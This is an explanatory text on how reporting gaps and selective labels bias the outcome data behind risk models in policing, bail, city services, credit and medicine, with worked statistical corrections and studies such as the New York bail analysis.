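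For crimes with a victim, an arrest usually requires a report, so arrest data miss most unreported crimes as well as reported crimes that lead to no arrest. Akpinar and colleagues cite national survey figures for 2018 in which 61% of aggravated assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported. Across all incidents in the 16-state data, Fogliato and colleagues found arrest rates of 50% for aggravated assault and 24% for rape. Multiplying the reporting and arrest rates suggests that about 30% of aggravated assaults and 6% of rapes lead to an arrest. The calculation is rough because the periods, places and definitions differ, but it shows why a score trained on arrests could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

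A difference in arrest rates can also offset a difference in reporting rates. Suppose victims in one area report 40% of crimes and police make an arrest in half of those cases, while victims in another report 50% and police make an arrest in 40%. Arrests capture 20% of crimes in both areas, so comparing arrests gives the correct ratio of crime between them, even though comparing victims' reports does not. Something like this may happen in the United States. Reporting rates tend to be higher for incidents with Black victims, and Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders.

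What the police do also affects how much crime people report. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, reported less crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. In a model that uses reported crime as its outcome, the drop would have looked like an improvement in safety. In some documented cases, police have also discouraged victims from filing complaints in order to lower the crime figures.

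It is therefore reasonable to claim that victims' reports are less vulnerable than arrests to feedback from patrols, but that doesn't mean they measure crime equally well everywhere. Whether they are better than arrests depends on the crime and the decision. Drug sales, for example, may have no victim who would report them. A burglary report rarely identifies the burglar, so a court could not use such reports to predict an individual's offending.

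### Reporting rates from duplicate reports

City governments rely on residents to report potholes, broken trees and similar problems, and several people often report the same one. Most analyses discard the duplicates, but Liu and colleagues use them to estimate the reporting rate without surveying or inspecting the whole city. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and any further reports show how quickly people report it once it is there.

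In this method the reporting rate, λ, is a number of reports per day instead of a share of events. The model assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ, and the chance of no report within t days is e^(−λt). The estimation has four steps:

1. Start the clock for each problem at its first report, and don't count that report.
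2. Stop the clock when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum, such as 100 days.
3. Count the further reports in between.
4. Divide the total number of further reports by the total number of days.

The analyst leaves out the first report because problems with no reports never enter the data. Counting it would give every problem in the data at least one report and make the estimated rate too high. An analyst who ended the observation period just before the second report would also get a biased estimate, because the count would always be zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the period may end at a time that depends on the reports so far, as when an agency inspects sooner after many complaints, provided that the end time doesn't depend on the unknown rate in any other way.

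Suppose an agency watches the problems in two neighbourhoods for a total of 200 days each, and each problem stays open for 14 days.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Further reports in 200 days | 100 | 20 |
| Reports per day (λ) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average wait for the first report | 2 days | 10 days |
| Chance of no report in 14 days | 0.1% | 25% |
| True problems if 75 are on record | 75 | About 100 |

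The records show 75 problems in both places, but the second neighbourhood has about a third more.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between June 2017 and June 2020. They modelled the logarithm of λ as a sum of effects for the type of problem, the condition of the tree, its risk score and the borough, to allow for differences between problems. Dangerous trees had much higher reporting rates than damage to roots and pavements. For similar problems, the rate in Manhattan was about twice the rate in Queens. The average delay before someone reported a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical root problem, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The rates differed by up to a factor of three between smaller areas.

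In New York, reporting rates were higher in denser areas and in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. In Chicago, density and the share of Black residents were related to reporting rates in the same direction as in New York, but some of the other relationships differed. It is therefore not safe to apply one city's correction to another.

The relative differences in delay are better supported than the delays in days. Fitting the New York data required adding a group of problems that receive no further reports during the observation period, with an estimated 66% of problems in it. The estimated delays are based on the reporting rate for the remaining problems. If problems in the added group also wait longer for their first report, the true average delays are longer than estimated.

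The researchers checked the estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when trees had fallen during them. They also compared the estimates with a common shortcut, which treats a low number of reported problems per tree as a sign of under-reporting. Areas with higher estimated reporting rates had slightly fewer reported problems per tree, so the shortcut would have misled the city about which areas under-report.

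Slow reporting was only part of the unequal service. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens, including the waits for an inspection and a work crew. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly, but the city resolved them slowly. The parks department was considering ranking jobs by when the problem probably began instead of when it was first reported, and sending inspectors to areas with low reporting rates.

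The method requires that several strangers can see the problem and that the agency keeps duplicate reports. It would not work well for bedbugs in a flat, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other before anyone complains.

### Using reports from neighbouring areas

Some events have too few duplicate reports but cluster in space. If a street has no flood report while all the streets around it do, it probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses this idea in a model that gives each area a hidden state, flooded or not, and makes flooding more likely when adjacent areas have flooded. The probability that someone reports a flooded area depends on its population, income, education, racial mix, age and home ownership. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that did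 not happen.

If the neighbours suggest a flood probability p and the reporting rate is r, the probability of a flood in an area without a report is:

P(flood | no report) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With p = 60% and r = 40%, this gives 47%. If residents reported 80% of floods, their silence would be stronger evidence and the probability would fall to 23%. Where the probability estimated from the neighbours is only 10%, a reporting rate of 40% gives 6%.

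The researchers fitted the model to flood reports from about the first four hours after Hurricane Ida reached New York in 2021, which came from 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts. The model predicted which tracts would have reports later with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a simple count of neighbouring tracts with reports and 0.63 for a standard spatial model. Using pooled data from three storms, the researchers estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents and 18% higher than for Hispanic residents.

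A version of the model with the same reporting rate everywhere predicted later reports just as well, so this test gives little support to the estimated differences between groups. Later reports come from the same residents with the same reporting habits, so a model could predict them well without locating the unreported floods. In simulations, where the researchers knew which areas had flooded, allowing for unequal reporting raised the AUROC for unreported floods from 0.52 to 0.64, but they had generated the data from the unequal-reporting model itself.

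When used to choose 100 tracts without reports for inspection, the unequal-reporting model selected a group whose racial and educational mix was closer to that of all tracts without reports. This would be evidence of accuracy only if the floods had affected all groups equally. The model can also fail when a whole district produces no reports for reasons that its population figures don't capture, because the lack of reports from neighbouring tracts then makes a flood seem unlikely.

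Areas with more renters had higher reporting rates for tree problems in one New York study but lower reporting rates for floods in the other. This may be because the studies adjusted for different characteristics, but the difference is still a reason not to use the reporting rate for one kind of event to correct reports of another.

### Correcting a risk for known error rates

Once a team has estimates of the error rates, it can correct the risk scores. Let p be the true risk and q the recorded risk for people with the same inputs. Let m be the false-negative rate, the share of true events that the records miss, and f the false-positive rate, the share of non-events that the records wrongly show as events. A record comes either from a true event that the institution caught or from a non-event that it recorded by mistake, so:

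q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − m)p

Solving for the true risk gives:

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

In the two-group example, group B has a recorded risk of 8%. With no false positives and 60% of events missed, the correction gives 0.08/0.4 = 20%, which is the true rate. Group A has a recorded risk of 16% with 20% of events missed, so its corrected risk is 0.16/0.8 = 20% as well. These results are sensitive to mistakes in the assumed error rates.

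| Assumed share of events missed | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected risk in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 2% | 15.8% |

Even a false-positive rate of 2% would account for about a fifth of the records when only 8% of people have one. A team that doesn't know the miss rate can calculate the rate at which its decision would change. At a threshold of 15%, group B qualifies if the records miss at least 46.7% of its events, so the team needs to know only whether the miss rate reaches that figure.

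The correction also magnifies random error. With 1,000 people in group B, dividing by 0.4 widens the 95% interval from 6.3%–9.7% to about 16%–24%, even if the team knows the miss rate exactly. If the formula gives a negative risk or one above 100%, the cause is either chance or a wrong error rate. When f and m add up to 100%, people with and without the event are equally likely to have a record, so the denominator is zero.

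The error rates must apply to the people whose scores the team corrects. Estimates cited by Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest that 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose a model gives an insured and an uninsured person the same 8% chance of having a diagnosis, and no diagnoses are false. The insured person's chance of having diabetes is then 9.5%, and the uninsured person's is 11.3%. Using one average miss rate for both would hide this difference. The 29% and 16% rates are also averages, and the 29% rate would be wrong for uninsured people who see a doctor regularly.

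### Bayesian measurement models

The formula needs a single value for each error rate, but a team often has only a range. A Bayesian measurement model represents this uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over the values the team considers plausible before seeing the records. The model treats each person's true outcome as unknown and estimates it together with the error rates, producing a distribution of possible risks.

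The prior remains important here even with a large dataset, although more data usually make it less so. Suppose a team believes that the records miss between 50% and 70% of events and contain no false positives. A recorded rate of 8% is then compatible with true rates from 16% to 27%, however many people the records cover. If the real miss rate were 20%, outside the team's range, the model could still fit the records perfectly, so a good fit would not show that the range was wrong.

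Mikhaeil and colleagues tried this approach on diabetes, using a national survey that includes both blood tests and diagnoses. Their model gives each person a hidden severity. A person has diabetes if the severity passes one threshold and is diagnosed if it passes a second, higher threshold, which is higher still for people without insurance. The researchers could not estimate the distances between the thresholds from the diagnoses, so they set those distances using the published miss rates of 29% and 16%.

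They fitted the model to the diagnoses and checked it against the blood tests. For both insured and uninsured people, its predictions were close to those of a regression trained on the true outcomes. Ordinary regressions on the diagnoses underestimated the risk, and adding insurance as an input made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. Leaving insurance out helped, but the measurement model, which used it, did better. This was a favourable test because good estimates of the miss rates existed for the same national population.

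Their second example simulates arrests and offending to show the effect of a wrong prior. When the researchers centred the priors on the true values, the model predicted offending about as well as a regression trained on offending itself, and its errors were unrelated to how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood. The priors for the effect of neighbourhood on offending and the effect of offending on arrests had to be strong. A wrong value for either made the predictions less accurate. A wrong value for the neighbourhood effect also produced errors that favoured some neighbourhoods over others, and researchers cannot determine the right value from arrest data.

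Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis of the uncertain values. If every plausible prior leads to the same decision, the team can act on it. Otherwise the team needs better evidence about reporting, such as an audit sample. They also warn that a correction based on race or another protected characteristic may break laws against treating people differently because of that characteristic, even when the correction makes the predictions fairer.

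### Whether people allow for reporting rates

An institution could show its staff the reporting rates and trust them to make the adjustment, instead of correcting the scores itself. De Martini and colleagues registered an experiment on this among Colombian police, *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (2025). In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) report preliminary results from 182 police captains, who usually command a station and allocate its patrols.

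In each round, the captains saw the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate in two fictional neighbourhoods, and could earn $5 for identifying the one with more crime. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, an earlier draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which one neighbourhood has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, and the other has 100 reports and a rate of 50%. Dividing the reports by the reporting rate gives 160 and 200 crimes, so the second neighbourhood has more crime. The researchers removed random variation from the reports so that this division always gave the right answer, and they provided an on-screen calculator.

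The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when the reporting rates reversed the order. The same was true of captains who had answered every question about the instructions correctly. According to the earlier draft, 30% of the captains never corrected for reporting, 20% always did, and the rest sometimes did. In rounds where one city's reporting rates were 30 points higher on average, captains were 20 points more likely to say that it had more crime, although crime was equally common in both cities.

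Making the reporting rates more prominent did not help. When captains could choose one extra piece of information to see alongside the reports, 36% chose something other than the reporting rate. Captains who thought real crime reports were reliable made the most mistakes, while those most aware of the gaps made few or none.

Some captains also received a recommendation from an algorithm that they knew corrected for reporting rates. Overall, this advice did not reduce captains' neglect of reporting rates. Captains who had ignored the rates in earlier rounds rejected the advice in about two thirds of the decisions where the correction mattered, but rejected an uncorrected algorithm's advice in only about a fifth.

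The registered plan described the choice as where to send a patrol, but González and colleagues treat it as a prediction about crime and caution that it does not measure real policing. Captains at work also have local knowledge, which they could not have about the fictional neighbourhoods, though they rarely have an exact reporting rate. The captains in the experiment saw the raw number of reports in every round, so the experiment does not show how they would have chosen if they had seen only corrected estimates.

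## Training and evaluating on cases selected by past decisions

If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court. Correcting for unequal reporting does not help, because the defendant never had the chance to miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they rejected, and hospitals with patients whom doctors did not test. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives hiring, tax audits and wildlife protection as further examples, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) adds prognosis after cardiac arrest.

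Let D = 1 mean that the decision revealed the outcome. A model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among people with inputs X whom judges released. The court needs P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for everyone with those inputs. A test on held-out released defendants likewise measures the model's performance only on people judges released. If the model then makes the decisions, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), each version determines whose outcomes the next version can learn from.

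### When reweighting works

Suppose 100 defendants come before a court. Judges release 70 of them, and 14 of those (20%) fail to appear. The records also show who had missed a court date before.

| | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier missed date | 60 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Earlier missed date | 40 | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Judges released most of the first group and only half of the second, so the 20% is too low for the whole caseload. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by weighting each released defendant by one divided by the chance of release for people with the same inputs. The weights are 60/50 = 1.2 in the first group and 40/20 = 2 in the second. The weighted number of failures among the 100 defendants is 5 × 1.2 + 9 × 2 = 24, so an estimated 24% would have failed if judges had released everyone.

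A model that uses earlier missed dates as an input would predict 10% and 45% without weights. The weights matter for overall rates, measures of accuracy, and models too simple to fit every kind of case.

The correction needs two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that released and detained people with the same recorded inputs have the same risk. The second, called positivity or overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that positivity often fails when experts make the decisions, because experts never let through cases they consider obviously high-risk. In New Hampshire, for example, some defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no observed outcomes,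 so a model's predictions for that group are extrapolated from other people.

The missing-at-random assumption fails if judges act on information that isn't in the records. Suppose judges could also see whether a relative had come to court, and detained people partly on that basis. Of the 30 detained defendants, perhaps 14 of the 20 with an earlier missed date and 3 of the other 10 would have failed to appear. The true rate of failure to appear would then be 31%, but the records would be the same as before, so the weighted estimate would still be 24%.

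The error can also go the other way. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that judges often set bail, and that a defendant who cannot raise the money may stay in jail. Some defendants are therefore missing from the data because they are poor, and they may be less risky than their records suggest.

### Worst-case bounds

Even with no assumption about the 30 detained defendants, the data show that between 14% and 44% of the 100 defendants would have failed to appear if judges had released everyone. The rate is 14% if none of the 30 would have failed to appear, and 44% if all of them would have.

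The width of this range, 30 points, is the share of defendants whom judges detained. The range would be just as wide with a million cases and the same release rate. Splitting the data by recorded inputs does not narrow it either. The range is 8% to 25% for people who had not missed a court date before and 22.5% to 72.5% for those who had. These ranges overlap slightly, so the data alone don't prove that people who have missed a court date are riskier.

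Measures of a model's performance have similar bounds. Suppose a model flags 20 of the 100 defendants as high risk. Judges released 12 of them, and 6 of those failed to appear, so the model seems to be right half the time. But no one knows whether the 8 who were detained would have appeared, so the model could be right about anywhere from 6 to 14 of the 20, or 30% to 70%.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If detained defendants are at least as likely to fail as released ones, the overall rate is at least 20%. If they are also at most twice as likely to fail, the overall rate is at most 26%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a general framework for evaluating models when unrecorded factors affect both the decision and the outcome. It covers measures such as squared error, true and false positive rates, and differences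 between groups. A team can report how much it can loosen the assumed limits before its conclusion changes, but it still has to justify those limits. Money bail is a reason to doubt even the mild assumption that detained people are at least as likely to fail.

### Contraction on a small caseload

Many courts assign a case to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release more people than others. The contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences to compare a model with judges, without guessing what any detained person would have done.

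Suppose two judges each see ten comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases nine, and three of them fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases six, and two of them fail to appear.

1. Start with the nine people whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what happened in all nine cases.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left equals the number whom the strict judge released. Here that means removing three and keeping six.
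4. Count the failures among those six and compare them with the strict judge's.

| Rank by predicted risk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to appear | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| After contraction | Detained | Detained | Detained | Released | Released | Released | Released | Released | Released |

The model removes two of the three failures, leaving one among the six people released. The strict judge had two failures at the same release rate. With ten cases per judge, this difference could easily be luck, so a real study pools thousands of cases.

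The person whom the lenient judge detained stays in detention, so the method compares the strict judge with a combination of the lenient judge and the model. It also works only for release rates up to the lenient judge's 90%, because it can detain more people but can't release anyone the lenient judge detained.

The method assumes that the two judges see similar caseloads, which is plausible if assignment is close to random. It also assumes that a released person's behaviour doesn't depend on which judge made the decision. The hardest assumption to defend is that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using unrecorded information. If the lenient judge had detained the one person whose manner in court suggested a high risk, the other nine would be unusually safe, and the judge's skill would be mistaken for the model's accuracy.

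*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, something that changes who gets released but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. It uses this approach to both train and evaluate models. D'Amour's commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) credits newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on the heuristics in current use and with more efficient statistical estimates.

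### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used contraction to compare a model with judges in New York City. Their data covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. They set aside about 203,000 of these cases for a final check, trained the model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938.

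Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those failed to appear. The model predicted failure to appear from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Among released defendants, its AUROC was 0.707. The researchers stress that we cannot tell from this figure whether the model would improve decisions, since a judge with better information might already rank defendants perfectly.

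Some of the evidence needs no assumption about detained people. The model predicted an average risk of 62.6% for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Judges might have recognised the risk and still thought detention too harsh, so Kleinberg and colleagues examined which defendants stricter judges detained.

One study compared judges who worked in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had detained more people in order of predicted risk, all its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third of them did, and the rest came from lower down the ranking,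 while riskier people were released.

The second group detained 6.6 percentage points more people, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. Under contraction, detaining 2.8 points more could have achieved the same reduction, and detaining 6.6 points more could have achieved a 20.1% reduction. On average across the four stricter groups, matching the judges' reduction with the model took 48% as many extra detentions as the judges made.

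The researchers tested whether the most lenient judges had unusual skill by training a model only on people these judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been better at screening out bad risks, the predicted rates would have been too low, but they were close to the actual rates at every level of risk. This supports the assumption behind contraction, although the test can't cover people whom every judge would have detained.

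If the model made every decision, it would release some people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated these people's outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had released, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random. In this simulation, the model reduced failures to appear by 24.7% while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Alternatively, it reduced the share of defendants detained from 26.4% to 15.4% while keeping failures constant.

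These estimates are less certain than the contraction results, but they don't depend entirely on the filled-in outcomes, because most of the reduction in failures came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released. In a worst-case check, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would detain would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, the reduction in failures shrank to about 14%, and the reduction in the jail population to about 19%.

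A further test casts doubt on the value of what judges see in court. The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then ranked defendants for release by that prediction. The model had no access to the defendants' manner or appearance, yet it made better decisions than the judges. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern seems to have added more noise than information.

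### The objection to failure to appear as the outcome

Judges may appear to make mistakes only because they care about an outcome the model does not predict. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose to predict failure to appear because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes flight risk more narrowly, as the only legal basis for decisions in non-felony cases, so omitted payoff bias is a stronger objection for felonies. The digest also notes that the study did not assess whether judges should set bail, or how much.

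Judges might, for example, have detained people who seemed violent even if they were likely to come back to court. To check this, the researchers measured how their model would affect other outcomes if it released the same share of defendants as the judges did. The model was trained only on failure to appear, but it would also reduce re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three crimes would reduce re-arrests for them by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and still do better than the judges on failure to appear. The researchers also used a separate dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where most states also asked judges to consider public safety. There, a model that predicted either failure to appear or re-arrest would reduce the combined rate by 18.8% at the judges' release rate.

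These checks answer the claim that judges were trading one recorded outcome for another, but they cannot show that the recorded outcomes are the right ones. Re-arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant, and a missed court date looks the same in the file whether the defendant fled or could not get there. The recorded outcomes also omit the harm that detention does to the defendant, such as a lost job, so a court would still have to decide how many detentions are justified to prevent one re-arrest or missed court date.

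Judges may also have been concerned about race. At the judges' release rate, 90.1% of the people the model would have detained were members of minority groups, compared with 88.9% of those the judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a version of the model designed to reduce racial disparities could still reduce failures to appear.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later studied the same 758,027 decisions and estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This figure is a share of judges and doesn't measure accuracy, although Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* interprets it to mean that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. According to the article, Rambachan stresses that whether replacing judges with algorithms would be an improvement depends on the goals of the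 justice system.

### Agreement among experts

When experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the experts' agreement as a label. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of being let through, they add the case to the training data with the outcome the experts expected. They then use inverse probability weights to correct for the remaining selection.

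One test of adding experts' labels used calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data included 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables each. Call workers chose which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether a child was living away from home within two years. The county could observe this outcome only for investigated referrals. Adding the experts' labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers were rarely certain enough to reject a referral with 95% confidence.

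The researchers then altered the data to represent very cautious workers who rejected only safe cases. A model trained only on investigated cases now gave some clearly safe cases high scores. Testing on investigated cases alone did not reveal this error, which appeared only when the test also included cases that workers had confidently rejected.

That simulation assumes that the experts are right. If they all share a misconception about some families, the model learns it and the test counts it as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also suggest using the comparison as a warning. If the outcome model gives high scores to cases that experts confidently reject, one of the two must be wrong, and someone should investigate which.

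### Reject inference in credit

Lenders use the term reject inference for methods that assign outcomes to applicants they turned down. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to predict whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, adds these predictions to the training data and retrains the model.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. A model trained on the approved applicants predicts a 10% default rate for the 400 rejected applicants, or 40 defaults, which makes the overall rate 7%. Retraining the model on these predictions adds no information, because they came from the approved applicants' data. If the lender believes that its loan officers spotted risks missing from the application form, it might multiply the predicted rate by 1.5, which gives 60 defaults among rejected applicants and an overall rate of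 9%. But the factor of 1.5 is an assumption. Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of them would default, to 43%, if all of them would.

A lender can get better evidence from credit bureau records of rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere. But these applicants are also a selected group, because another lender approved them. The lender can avoid this problem by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and seeing how they repay, though this leads to some extra defaults.

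### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, a judge who released everybody would reveal the failure-to-appear rate for all defendants. No judge does this, but lenient judges come close. If a judge releases 80% of defendants and 24% of those fail to appear, there are about 19 known failures and 20 unknown outcomes per 100 defendants. The overall rate must then be between about 19% and 39%. The range would be wider for a judge who released 70%, because more outcomes would be unknown.

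Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extrapolate across judges to estimate the failure rate if every defendant were released. Suppose the failure rate among released defendants is 20% for judges who release 60%, 22% for those who release 70%, and 24% for those who release 80%. A straight line through these points reaches 28% at a release rate of 100%. If the failure rate rises faster than this at release rates above 80%, the true figure is higher. The method doesn't require judges to agree on who is risky, but it needs enough judges with high release rates to make the extrapolation to 100% believable.

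The study used 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. It defined misconduct as either failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. If judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been an estimated 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

The same extrapolation lets them estimate whether an algorithm treats Black and White defendants differently when they would behave alike if released. They trained a model on released defendants without using race and set it to recommend release for the same share of defendants as judges released. It recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 7.9 points. A simpler estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower, so selection had a small effect on this measure in New York.

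Selection mattered more for accuracy. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) presents a linear model that corrects for selection. The model needs only certain averages, including the overall misconduct rate and the correlation between misconduct and each input, and each can be estimated by extrapolating across judges. The method also adjusts the inputs. If Black defendants have more earlier convictions than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, it subtracts the difference.

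The usual model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new model removed this gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to correcting for selection. The adjustment's legal status is unclear because it uses race explicitly. The outcome includes arrests, which are an uneven measure of offending.

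### Known population rates

Researchers may know how common a disease is even when most people have not been tested for it. Balachandar and colleagues use this knowledge as a constraint in a study of breast cancer among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram during the ten-year study period, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer.

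National statistics suggested that 2% of all the women would develop breast cancer. Tested women account for 0.51 × 3%, or about 1.5 percentage points of this. The remaining 0.5 points must come from the 49% without a test, so their average risk is about 1%. The calculation gives the total for untested women but does not show which of them are at risk.

To estimate individual risks, the researchers modelled cancer and testing together. Each woman's risk depends on her recorded features and on an unrecorded factor, such as symptoms that only a doctor saw. Her chance of being tested rises with her risk, and can also depend on other things, such as her age or access to care. Besides imposing the 2% rate, the researchers assumed that some features, such as height, affect testing only through the risk of disease, which they call an expertise constraint. Under this constraint, a tall woman may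 be more likely to get a test because her risk is higher, but not because of her height itself.

Constraining the model to match the known rate of 2% prevented a serious error. Britain invites women to regular screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are often unusual in some way. Without the constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, because that was the pattern among tested women. With it, the estimated risk kept rising, in line with earlier medical research.

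Balachandar and colleagues could partly check the predictions for women without a test, because some of them returned for a later visit. Among those who returned, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. These women may differ from those who did not return, so this check is itself subject to selection. The model's estimates of the unrecorded factor also reflected family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had deliberately withheld from the model. Women with a high estimate were about twice as likely to have such a history. The method also depends on the 2% being right for this group of women.

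### What missing labels leave uncertain about fairness and accuracy

An institution may want to know whether another decision rule would be more accurate for two groups and no less fair. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe each rule by its error rate in each group and the difference between the groups on a measure of fairness. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule improves one of these three numbers without making another worse.

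Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its exact value. Otherwise the data may only put bounds on it. The results below apply to yes-or-no outcomes, with fairness measured by the difference between groups in how often the rule selects their members.

| | No assumption about why labels are missing | Missing at random, with overlap |
|---|---|---|
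| Difference in selection rates | Identified | Identified |
| Error rate in each group | Only bounded | Identified |
| The frontier | Only bounded | Identified |

The difference in selection rates depends only on the rule's decisions, so missing outcomes don't affect it. The right-hand column uses inverse probability weights, which require strict overlap, meaning that every kind of person's chance of having an observed outcome must be above some fixed positive minimum.

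Bounds can still show whether an institution should keep its current rule. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that it is enough to check the case most favourable to the current rule, in which that rule is right about every person whose outcome is missing. Suppose a group has 100 people, 70 of them with known outcomes. The current rule makes 20 errors on the 70, and an alternative makes 8. The two rules disagree about 10 of the other 30 people. Even if the alternative is wrong about all 10, it makes 18 errors and the current rule makes 20. The rules agree about the remaining 20 people, so any errors there add equally to both totals. The alternative is therefore more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. If the rules disagreed about 15 people, the alternative could make 23 errors to the current rule's 20, and the data would not show which rule is more accurate.

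If an alternative passes this test in both groups and does not widen the difference in selection rates, the current rule cannot be on the frontier. The proof also shows how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. This could matter in American employment law, which prohibits a practice with a disparate impact if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

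Even the results without an assumption about selection require that every kind of person has some observed outcomes of both types, so they do not apply to groups whom judges always detain. The paper, a draft from October 2026, proves the results mathematically, and the software and applications to real data are still in preparation.

### Selection, a faulty proxy and treatment effects together

Hospital programmes often have three problems at once: some outcomes are missing, the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for illness, and the programme changes both the recorded outcome and the illness. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, show this with data from the study of medical costs as a proxy for health needs. They calculated how often high cost wrongly indicated high need, and how often high need occurred without high cost.

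| Patients | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled in the care programme | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

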